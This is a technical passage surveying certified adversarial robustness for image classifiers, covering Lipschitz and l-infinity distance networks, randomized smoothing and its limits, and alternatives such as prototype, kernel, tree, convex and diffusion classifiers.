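An l2 certificate is of little use against l-infinity attacks. Changing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a change of l2 length 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table above. Conversely, a certified l2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.65/255, less than one brightness level.

Designers can constrain the layers in the l-infinity norm directly, but this makes weighted sums very weak. For a unit to be 1-Lipschitz in this norm, the absolute values of its weights must add up to at most 1, so it can do little more than average its inputs. Suppose a unit must detect whether any of 3,072 inputs is 1 when the rest are 0. If it treats all inputs alike, each has a weight of 1/3,072, and a single 1 raises the output by only about 0.0003. Sorting in pairs can find the largest input, but each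 layer only halves the number of candidates, so it takes 12 layers.

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum with a distance. Each unit stores a point w and outputs

max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

where the maximum is over all inputs i and b is an offset. If no input moves by more than t, none of the differences changes by more than t, and neither does the largest. Every layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm without any constraint on w or b. With w at zero, one unit detects a single 1 among any number of inputs at full strength. For inputs that are never negative, as pixel values are, one such unit also computes max(x₁, x₂) and certifies the full 0.75 in the running example.

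With several classes, the certificate is half the margin. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) reports that large enough networks of this kind can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm on a bounded region. However, they are awkward to train because the maximum depends on a single input, so each example produces a gradient for only one of the values in a unit's w.

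*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) compares the two designs on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Two layers of distance units can represent any Boolean function exactly, but shallow GroupSort networks cannot. The paper also proves that standard Lipschitz networks cannot achieve certain l-infinity guarantees. It introduces SortNet, which includes both GroupSort and distance networks as special cases. Its units can use the second-largest value, the third-largest and so on, as well as the largest. SortNet did better at 8/255 than every ReLU network with certified training in the previous section.

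### Scores that are distances

The best possible certificate is the distance to the boundary. A signed-distance classifier is a two-class network whose score equals this distance, with a plus sign on one side of the boundary and a minus sign on the other. For example, dividing the linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 by 5 gives a signed-distance classifier. At the point (3, 4), its score is 4, which is the distance from that point to the boundary.

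If a 1-Lipschitz score is zero on the boundary, its absolute value at any point is at most the distance to the boundary. It is less than that distance when the score rises too slowly. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) state that if the score is smooth and its slope is exactly 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, then it equals the signed distance near the boundary. They used this to build what they call unitary-gradient networks. Béthune and colleagues (2023) used 1-Lipschitz networks to learn signed distances for deciding whether an input belongs to a single known class.

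Smoothness is essential to the condition. The score 1.25 − max(x₁, x₂) has slope 1 almost everywhere, but beyond the corner of its boundary, its absolute value can be 1 where the distance to the boundary is 1.41. This happens because the score has a fold that crosses the boundary at the corner.

A score whose boundary encloses a class also can't be smooth with slope 1 everywhere. Suppose class A occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line. The signed distance is 1 − |x|, which has a sharp peak at 0. Any smooth score that is zero at both ends must have a slope of zero somewhere between them, and near that point it changes too slowly to equal the distance. An exact score therefore needs folds where the nearest boundary point switches from one part of the boundary to another, and the network has to learn where those folds belong.

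## Can a guarantee be had by averaging over random noise?

Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, which requires a network designed for it, randomized smoothing works with any classifier because it builds a second classifier on top of the original. The original, called the base classifier, labels many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. The second, called the smoothed classifier, returns the most common label. The noise added to each input value is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma).

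The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, whose decision boundary can differ from the base classifier's. Suppose the input is a single number, and the base classifier outputs B between 0.10 and 0.11 and A everywhere else. The input 0 is 0.10 away from the base classifier's boundary. With σ at 0.5, only about 0.8% of the noisy copies of that input fall between 0.10 and 0.11, so A wins the vote. B can't win at any other input either, so the smoothed classifier always outputs A and has no decision boundary.

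Sutton and colleagues showed that random tests provide little information about how close a network's own boundary is. Smoothing avoids this problem by providing a guarantee for a different classifier.

### From votes to a distance

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved on two earlier guarantees and proved the radius that most later work uses. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the most likely class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The certified radius in the l2 norm is

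R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into z. A share of 0.5 gives 0, 0.977 gives 2, 0.99 gives 2.33 and 0.01 gives −2.33.

The formula is easiest to derive from a linear base classifier. If an input is at distance t from the flat boundary, a noisy copy stays on the same side with probability Φ(t/σ), because only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. This probability is p_A, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) = t/σ, which changes by exactly 1/σ per unit of distance.

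No other base classifier can make this quantity change faster. Moving the input shifts all of its noisy copies, and class A loses the most votes when the base classifier assigns A to the points where the density of copies falls by the largest factor. That factor depends only on a point's position along the direction of the move, so the worst-case classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the move. Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability is therefore 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier.

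Moving the input a distance r can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ. The two classes therefore cannot tie until 2r/σ reaches the original gap between these two values, and solving for r at that point gives the formula.

With σ at 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. In the linear example from the first section, the point (3, 4) is 4 away from the boundary. With σ at 2, p_A is 0.977 and the formula gives exactly 4. For a curved boundary, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance, but Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

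### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it by sampling. The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. Take one minus this limit as the upper limit on p_B.
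5. If the lower limit is above 0.5, return the class and a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit is about 0.989. The radius at σ = 0.5 is then 1.145 instead of 1.163, so sampling reduces it only slightly here.

Finite sampling reduces the certified radius more when the votes are nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which certifies a radius of only 3.8σ. When σ is 0.5, the radius is at most 1.9, even for a base classifier that always gives the same answer. The maximum is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 4.3σ with a million, so certifying a much larger radius requires a larger σ.

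The 99.9% confidence level reflects the randomness of the noise samples. For any one input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, so among 10,000 certificates, one should expect at most ten false ones. A correct certificate covers every change within its radius, so the 0.1% is not the chance that an attack succeeds. Running the procedure repeatedly on the same input and keeping the largest radius would invalidate the confidence level.

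Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with the hardware of the time. Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies of the image. On ImageNet, using 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, and the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

The certificate applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, which the program only approximates. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and make the program abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a slightly smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

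*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports computing certificates almost ten times faster by using a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise, instead of relying on samples alone. Noise at these levels moves inputs across many of a ReLU network's linear regions, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how the method accounts for the approximation error.

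### Removing the noise before classifying

A larger σ increases the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to recognise. With σ at 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 28, nearly 15 times the largest radius that can be certified at that σ. Ordinary networks fail on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 using a σ of 0.25, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Using a σ of 1, they certified 12% at a radius of 3, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

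*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model to clean up each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, so the program can select the strength that matches σ. The two networks together form the base classifier, and the proof needs no change.

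Smoothing worked better with a single denoising step than with the hundreds of small steps used to generate an image. Carlini and colleagues suggest that all the information about the original image is already available at the first step, and that each later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of it.

On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71.1%, compared with 57% for the best earlier smoothing method and 33% for an earlier method with a purpose-built denoiser. At a radius of 3, which requires heavy noise, it certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5 after the classifier had some extra training on denoised images. That training added about 2.5 points at each radius, because denoised images still differ from clean ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised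 Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the same mismatch.

### Choosing the noise for each image

The σ that gives the largest radius varies from image to image. A program can't pick the best σ for each image, because a small change to the input might change its choice, and the proof assumes that σ stays the same. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ need only be constant within the certified radius. One smoothed classifier chooses σ, and a second uses that σ to classify the image. The final answer's certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, so if the choice of σ is certified up to 0.8 and the class up to 1.2, the answer is certified up to 0.8. Each stage gets half of the permitted error rate.

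The table gives Sun and colleagues' results on ImageNet as percentages, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Every row uses diffusion denoising. Multiscale is an earlier adaptive method that tries several noise levels σ and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate.

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ of 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ of 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
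| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at the three smaller radii, but it is not the best method at any radius in the table. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better than dual smoothing up to a radius of 1.5, but certifies nothing at 2.0, which is beyond its ceiling of 3.2σ, or 1.6. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing certifies 45.3% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25, but its 6.7% at 2.0 is higher than that of any fixed σ. Its advantage is that one classifier covers a wide range of radii, but it takes 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for a fixed σ. At a radius of 0.5, the 2022 results of Carlini and colleagues are higher on both datasets, though Carlini and colleagues used ten times as many copies on CIFAR-10.

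### Comparison with deterministic certificates

In the l2 norm, smoothing certifies more images than Lipschitz networks do, except perhaps at very small radii. The clearest comparison is on ImageNet at a radius of 1, where neither method uses extra training data. The best smoothing method in Carlini and colleagues' survey certifies 44.6% of images, about twice the 22.4% certified by Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network LipNeXt.

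The smoothing and Lipschitz results for CIFAR-10 are published at different radii, but they can still be compared because certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows. Without extra data, smoothing certifies 60.4% at 0.5, while the best Lipschitz network in the previous section certifies 49.0% at the easier radius of 0.42. With extra data, diffusion denoising certifies 65.5% at 0.5, and LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42. However, the classifier behind the smoothing result was first trained on a large collection of real photographs, whereas LipNeXt's extra data were generated images. At 36/255, or about 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 81.7%. The smoothing figure there must lie between 79.3%, its result at 0.25, and 91.2%, its clean accuracy, so either method could be ahead at that radius.

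Smoothing also takes far more computation than LipNeXt's single pass. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report, 100,000 passes for one CIFAR-10 certificate take about two minutes on an A100 processor. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that even the hundreds or thousands of passes needed for a prediction rule out real-time use. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that memory use also grows in proportion to the number of copies, although a program can process the copies in smaller batches if there is time.

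### Small and narrow classes lose ground

In the first example, smoothing erased a thin strip of class B. This is an improvement if the strip was a flaw in the base classifier, but a loss if it was a real class.

Suppose class B occupies the whole interval from −1 to 1. Noise can push copies of an input near one end of the interval out past either end, so B loses votes and its boundary moves inwards. The smoothed boundary is at ±0.93 when σ is 1 and at ±0.48 when σ is 1.4. When σ is above 1.48, fewer than half the copies stay inside the interval even when the input is at the centre, so the smoothed classifier never predicts B.

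This happens at much lower noise levels in high dimensions, because the length of the noise is about σ√d. A class that fills a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 loses its majority at the centre once σ exceeds about 0.18, and the program can then certify nothing for that class. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove that with c classes, a region inside a ball of radius R disappears altogether when σ exceeds R√(c/d). For this ball and ten classes, the limit is 0.57.

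Regions that extend to infinity also shrink if they are narrow. If a class occupies a right-angled corner in two dimensions, only a quarter of the noisy copies of the tip land inside it. With two classes, the smoothed boundary therefore retreats into the corner by about 0.77σ. If ten flat faces meet at right angles, it retreats by about 4.7σ. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the retreat of a cone-shaped region is proportional to σ. With two classes, any region that lies within a half-space but does not fill it shrinks if σ is large enough.

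They also found that accuracy became less even across CIFAR-10 classes. As σ rose from 0.12 to 1 in networks trained with noise, accuracy fell from 93% to 73% on the best class and from 68% to 21% on the worst. The average certified radius of correctly classified images kept growing with σ, from 0.34 to 1.80 at σ = 3. But the average over all images, counting errors as zero, peaked at about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

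These results fit the theory but don't prove that shrinking regions are the cause. Heavy noise may instead make cats, the worst class in the example, harder to tell from other animals. The ball argument also depends on a class's region being bounded, but in a base classifier the region can extend well beyond the range of valid pixel values. Training on noisy images encourages this, because many of those images lie outside that range.

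Such training only partly solves the problem, because it can enlarge compact classes too much and make them dominate others. Using ten noisy copies of each training image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 67% to 76% at a σ of 0.12, but only from 22% to 28% at a σ of 1. With 50 copies, accuracy on the worst class was lower than with one copy at three of the four noise levels tested.

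### Why the l-infinity guarantee weakens with dimension

An l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d for an input with d values, by the conversion in the previous section. The radius of 1.16 from the earlier example converts to 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8/255 on ImageNet, whose images are larger.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, that changing the kind of noise can't help much if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every input value. They consider a base classifier that adds up all d inputs and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who raises every input by t raises the total by d·t. The random amounts partly cancel, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. A t of about σ/√d is therefore enough to noticeably change the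 vote. The shape of the noise hardly matters, because the sum of many independent amounts is close to Gaussian.

For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their limit for any such noise is about 7.1σ/√d, or 2.3/255 on ImageNet with σ at 0.5. Gaussian noise already guarantees 2.3σ/√d, so another distribution could improve on it by a factor of about three at most. Uniform noise is far worse, with a limit proportional to 1/d. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2020) obtained the best l-infinity results for smoothing by converting Gaussian l2 guarantees to l-infinity ones.

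The effect on CIFAR-10 depends on epsilon, the size of the l-infinity change. A change of 2/255 has an l2 length of at most 0.43. Diffusion denoising certifies 65.5% of images at an l2 radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least 65.5% at 2/255. This is about the same as the best ReLU network with certified training, though that network used no extra data. At 8/255 the l2 length can reach 1.74. Dual smoothing certifies 8.8% at a radius of 1.75, far below the 40.4% that SortNet certifies at 8/255.

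One reply to the dimension argument, from Cohen and colleagues, is that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If an image's width and height double, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double. Since √d also doubles, the l-infinity radius stays the same and the l2 radius doubles. Another reply is that the limit assumes a certificate based only on the class probabilities. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points to methods that use more information or first reduce the dimension of the input.

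Some papers describe a similar problem for the l2 norm. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an l2 radius limit of 5/√d times the distance within which a given share of the noise falls. For Gaussian noise, that distance is about σ√d, so the limit is roughly 5σ in any dimension. The radius shrinks with dimension only if σ has to shrink too.

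### Smoothing a Lipschitz network

Zhang and colleagues mention a hybrid by Delattre and colleagues that combines smoothing with a Lipschitz network. Such a hybrid could give a tighter bound than smoothing alone. Suppose the base classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1 instead of a vote, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Averaging over noise can't increase this rate. Smoothing alone limits the rate to about 0.4/σ, which is 0.8 when σ is 0.5, while a base network with an L of 0.5 limits it to 0.5.

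The hybrid could also need fewer samples. The variance of such a score across noisy copies is at most (σL)², or 0.0625 here, while that of a yes-or-no vote can reach 0.25. About a quarter as many copies would then give the same precision. However, the designer can no longer use an arbitrary pretrained network. And because the score needs at least two units of distance to rise from 0 to 1, it can't separate nearby classes with much confidence.

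Sun and colleagues suggest another combination for future work, in which a smoothed classifier would choose among several networks with deterministic certificates. As in dual smoothing, the final radius would be the smaller of the classifier's radius and the chosen network's. Each network could specialise in certain images, but the choice between them would still require sampling and would hold only with a stated confidence.

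## Do other kinds of classifier give more control?

In a deep network, nobody can identify which weights determine a particular piece of the decision boundary. Some other classifiers have boundaries that follow from things a designer can inspect, such as stored examples or lists of thresholds, and the distance from an input to the boundary is often easy to compute. However, these classifiers tend to be less accurate than deep networks, especially on photographs.

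### Nearest neighbours and prototypes

A prototype classifier learns the positions of a set of points, called prototypes, in training and gives each input the label of the closest one. It uses fewer points than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each input with all its training examples. In the l2 norm, the boundary between two prototypes of different classes is the flat surface halfway between them.

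Suppose the nearest prototype is at distance d₁ from the input, and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance d₂. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by r raises the first distance to at most d₁ + r and lowers the second to no less than d₂ − r. The prediction can't change while d₁ + r is smaller than d₂ − r, so the certified radius is

(d₂ − d₁)/2.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) proved this for a broad class of distances, including the l2 and l-infinity norms, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*. Computing the certificate takes one extra arithmetic operation. Their classifier certified the whole test set in the 15 seconds that randomized smoothing needed for one CIFAR-10 image.

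The formula is exact when the input lies directly between the two prototypes, but it can be very loose elsewhere. Put a class A prototype at (−1, 0) and a class B prototype at (1, 0), so that the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. The input (−0.5, 10) is 0.5 from this line. Its distances to the prototypes are about 10.01 and 10.11, so the formula certifies a radius of only 0.05. For two prototypes in the l2 norm, the exact distance is

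(d₂² − d₁²)/(2D),

where D is the distance between the prototypes. Here this gives (102.25 − 100.25)/4, or 0.5.

An attack that moves straight toward the class B prototype overestimates the distance to the boundary, because it crosses only after 3.4 units. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) points out that earlier work had mistaken this straight path for the shortest one, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

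With many prototypes, the exact l2 distance takes more work to compute, but the number of cases doesn't explode as it does in a ReLU network. The points closer to a given class B prototype than to any class A prototype form a convex region with flat faces. Finding the point in that region nearest to the input is a standard convex problem, and there is only one per rival prototype. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, solved these problems for an MNIST classifier with 4,000 prototypes in about half a second per digit. The exact distance averaged 1.99, compared with 0.39 from the simple formula. For one of the earlier classifiers by Saralajew and colleagues, the exact calculation raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58 from 34.4% to 67.1% without changing the classifier.

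This only works if the classifier measures distance in a suitable norm. Voráček and Hein prove that the exact problem is NP-hard for classifiers that use the l-infinity norm, again by a reduction from 3-SAT.

The training loss matters as much as the geometry. Saralajew and colleagues used a loss based on the difference between d₁ and d₂, so training directly increases the certified radius. A related prototype model that they trained with cross-entropy classified 98.3% of clean MNIST digits correctly, but an attack with an l-infinity epsilon of 0.3 changed the answer for all of them. The model trained on distances had 96.3% clean accuracy and 79.4% certified accuracy. Ordinary cross-entropy training can therefore leave the boundary close to the data even when the boundary is defined entirely by points that a person can inspect.

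On MNIST, learned prototypes have competed well with networks. In Voráček and Hein's 2022 comparison, their prototype classifier had 97.3% clean accuracy and 73.0% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58, compared with 62.8% for the best deterministic network certificate. A smoothed network had higher certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5, with 81.8% to the prototype classifier's 75.5%, but at a radius of 2 it had 0% and the prototype classifier had 56.1%.

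On CIFAR-10, however, the same kind of classifier had only 49.2% clean accuracy and 36.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. Saralajew and colleagues did better by replacing each prototype with a flat surface of 100 dimensions, which can represent some of the variation within a class. Their classifier had 59.5% clean accuracy and 44.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, still far below every 1-Lipschitz network in the earlier table. Voráček and Hein blame the l2 distance, which poorly measures whether two photographs show the same thing. Shifting a picture of a dog slightly to one side can change most of its pixels, while replacing the dog with a cat on the same background may change fewer.

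*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) allows classes to share stored patterns. A pattern can count as evidence for a class by being close to the input or far from it. The model measures closeness as exp(−d/s), where d is the distance between the input and the pattern and s is a width. Each class score is a weighted average over the patterns.

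They prove robustness guarantees for this model, and a simple one follows from the formula. Closeness changes by at most 1/s per unit of distance, and the weights add to one, so no class score can change faster than 1/s. Two scores that differ by 0.3 therefore can't become equal until the input has moved at least 0.15·s. The model did better than other prototype classifiers that work directly on the input.

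### Kernel machines and Gaussian processes

Kernel machines also compare an input with stored points, but they add up the influence of all of them. The most common kernel is a bell-shaped bump around each training example xᵢ, and the score is

a₁·k(x, x₁) + a₂·k(x, x₂) + …, with k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2s²)).

Training chooses the weights aᵢ, and the boundary is the set of points where the positive and negative bumps cancel.

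The smoothness of the kernel limits how fast the score can change. A bump of width s is never steeper than 0.61/s, so the slope of the score is at most 0.61/s times the sum of the absolute weights. Dividing the score by this limit gives a certified radius. For example, suppose there is a class A point at 0 with weight 1, a class B point at 2 with weight −1, and s is 1. The boundary is at 1. At the input 0, the score is 0.865 and the slope limit is 1.21, so the certified radius is 0.71, compared with a true distance of 1 to the boundary.

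This limit becomes very loose with thousands of training points, because the bumps can't all be steepest at the same place and in the same direction. Wider bumps lower the slope, but they also blur small regions, much as heavy noise does in randomized smoothing.

A tighter method examines only the neighbourhood of one input. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to Gaussian processes, which use kernels to describe a probability distribution over possible score functions and so produce class probabilities. The method computes the lowest and highest probability of a class over a region around the input. In a two-class problem, the prediction is robust throughout the region if the lowest probability of the predicted class is above one half. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*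 (2021) covers most kernels in practical use, as well as regression.

Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, bound a classifier's vulnerability to attack over the entire input space, so their method needs no separate calculation for each input. Their guarantee covers attacks that try to turn a confidently classified input into a confident misclassification. It is weaker than a certified radius because it allows the prediction to change as long as the classifier becomes unsure.

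The evidence for these guarantees comes mostly from small problems. Blaas and colleagues used a two-dimensional artificial dataset, a collection of spam emails and part of MNIST. Training a Gaussian process exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so even the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 are difficult. A kernel on raw pixels also has the same weakness as a prototype classifier, since it measures how alike images are by pixel distance.

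### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether x₃ is above 0.5, and assigns a class at the end of each path. Each path corresponds to a box in the input space, so the boundary consists of flat faces, each perpendicular to an axis and located at a threshold that anyone can read from the tree.

The distance from an input to a box is easy to compute. In the l-infinity norm, it is the largest amount that a single coordinate must move for the input to enter the box. For a single tree, the exact distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these distances over all boxes with a different class.

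Single trees are rarely accurate, so practical systems add up the outputs of many. Verifying the sum is still manageable if every tree is a stump, which tests only one coordinate. An l-infinity attacker can choose each coordinate independently, so a verifier can find the worst value of each coordinate separately and add up the results.

Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.5), epsilon is 0.1 and the score is the sum of three stumps:

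- 0.6 if x₁ is above 0.45, otherwise −0.6
- 0.3 if x₁ is below 0.55, otherwise −0.3
- 0.5 if x₂ is above 0.2, otherwise −0.5

The score is 1.4. Taking the worst case of each stump separately gives −0.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.4, which is negative and so doesn't prove the prediction robust. But x₁ can't be both below 0.45 and above 0.55, so the first two stumps always sum to at least −0.3. The true worst case is therefore 0.2, and the prediction is robust. In the l2 norm, the coordinates share a single perturbation budget, and choosing which thresholds to cross becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

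Slightly deeper trees make even the l-infinity problem hard. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), by Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, turns each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a tree that tests the clause's three variables. With 50 clauses, each tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and −50 if it is false. The outputs sum to 50 when every clause is true and to at most −1 otherwise, so finding any input with a positive score solves the formula. As with ReLU networks, this is a worst-case result, and the paper leaves open whether the ensembles people train in practice are easier.

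Boosting, the usual way to train such an ensemble, adds one tree at a time to correct the errors that remain. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Andriushchenko and Hein, presents a boosting method that chooses each new tree based on the worst case within epsilon. The method computes this worst case exactly for stumps. For deeper trees, it adds up each tree's own worst case, which is the safe but loose calculation from the example.

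The table gives clean and certified accuracy, in per cent, from the 2020 comparison by Saralajew and colleagues. The last row is for a ReLU network trained with IBP.

| Classifier | MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 96.3 / 79.4 | 40.7 / 20.4 |
| Robust boosted trees | 97.3 / 87.5 | 41.5 / 25.3 |
| Network with IBP training | 98.3 / 92.0 | 49.5 / 32.0 |

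Trees probably do well on MNIST because most digit pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a threshold at 0.5 gives the same answer after any change of up to 0.3. Photographs have few pixels this close to 0 or 1. The IBP network was already ahead on both datasets in 2020, and later networks have widened the gap on CIFAR-10.

### Networks that are convex in their input

A function is convex if its graph never falls below any of its tangents. Suppose a two-class network has a convex score f, and f is positive at the input x. The tangent at x is then a floor under the score everywhere. The score can't reach zero before the floor does, so the certified radius is

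f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

This is the distance formula for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights, but here it also gives a provably safe distance when the boundary is curved or folded.

Reversing the sign of the one-unit network from earlier sections makes it convex, with score max(x₁, x₂) − 1.25. At (2.25, 2.25) the score is 1, and a Lipschitz certificate proves an l2 radius of 1, although the boundary is 1.41 away. The point lies on a fold, where the slope is (1, 0) on one side and (0, 1) on the other. Any weighted average of these slopes also defines a valid tangent. The average (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71, and dividing the score by this length certifies the full 1.41.

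There is no such guarantee for the other class, because a lower bound on a negative score doesn't limit how soon the score can rise to zero. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the score is −0.75, and the same tangent puts the boundary 1.06 away when it is only 0.75 away.

A ReLU network's score is a convex function of its input if none of the weights after the first layer is negative, because adding convex functions and applying max(0, z) both preserve convexity. The inputs with scores of zero or below then form a convex region, without dents or holes.

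*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023), by Pfrommer and colleagues, argues that a guarantee for one class is often enough. Spammers want their emails to pass as legitimate, but hardly anyone wants to disguise a legitimate email as spam, so spam would be the class with positive scores. The method gives certified radii in every lp norm almost immediately, without sampling. For the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, its certificates match or beat the best earlier ones, and the paper describes the l2 and l-infinity results as competitive.

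The paper's theory suggests that convex classifiers could perform much better on CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs than the trained ones did. The method is also poorly suited to problems with many classes, because it distinguishes between two classes and protects only one of them.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model trained with class labels can classify images itself, as well as clean them up for a separate classifier in smoothing. The program adds noise to the image and, for each class, uses the model to estimate that noise as if the image belonged to that class. It averages each class's squared error over many noise samples and strengths, then picks the class with the smallest average. A small error means that the image is relatively probable under that class, so the program in effect compares likelihoods.

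Chen, Dong and colleagues prove in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) that a diffusion classifier has a bounded Lipschitz constant. As in randomized smoothing, averaging over noise limits how fast the output can change with the input. This bound and the gap between the class probabilities give a certified radius.

A single limit on the slope gives small radii, however, so Chen and colleagues extend the classifier to images that already contain Gaussian noise. The limit then depends on the class probability and is much stricter when the probability is close to one. In the earlier smoothing example, with σ at 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the certified radius was 1.16. A single slope limit of about 0.8 would have certified a radius of only 0.61.

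On CIFAR-10, this method certifies over 80% of images at an l2 radius of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5, using one existing diffusion model and no extra data. That is slightly better than denoised smoothing at the smaller radius and clearly better at the larger one, although denoised smoothing used extra training photographs. Of the alternatives in this section, only diffusion classifiers have strong certified results on photographs.

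These classifiers don't make the boundary any easier to inspect, since it still depends on a large trained network. The guarantee comes from the averaging and, like others based on Gaussian noise, is weak in the l-infinity norm. The program also has to run the model once per class for every noisy copy, or a thousand times per copy on ImageNet unless it can rule out most classes early.

### A simple classifier on top of learned features

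Prototypes do poorly on raw photographs, so designers often let a deep network process the image first. This network, the feature extractor, turns the image into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier, the head, then classifies. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues review thirteen such designs and find that most of the heads are closely related to kernel machines with bell-shaped bumps. These designs are about as accurate as ordinary deep networks, but the head's guarantee does not necessarily apply to the whole system.

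The head's certificate still applies, but to changes in the features. If the head certifies a radius of 0.5 in feature space and the extractor can stretch distances by a factor of 100, a change of 0.005 to the image may be enough to leave the safe region. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) state a theorem in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that if the extractor stretches distances from the input by a factor of at most L, a radius of ε in feature space guarantees a radius of ε/L at the input. Without a known L, the certificate gives no information about changes to the image.

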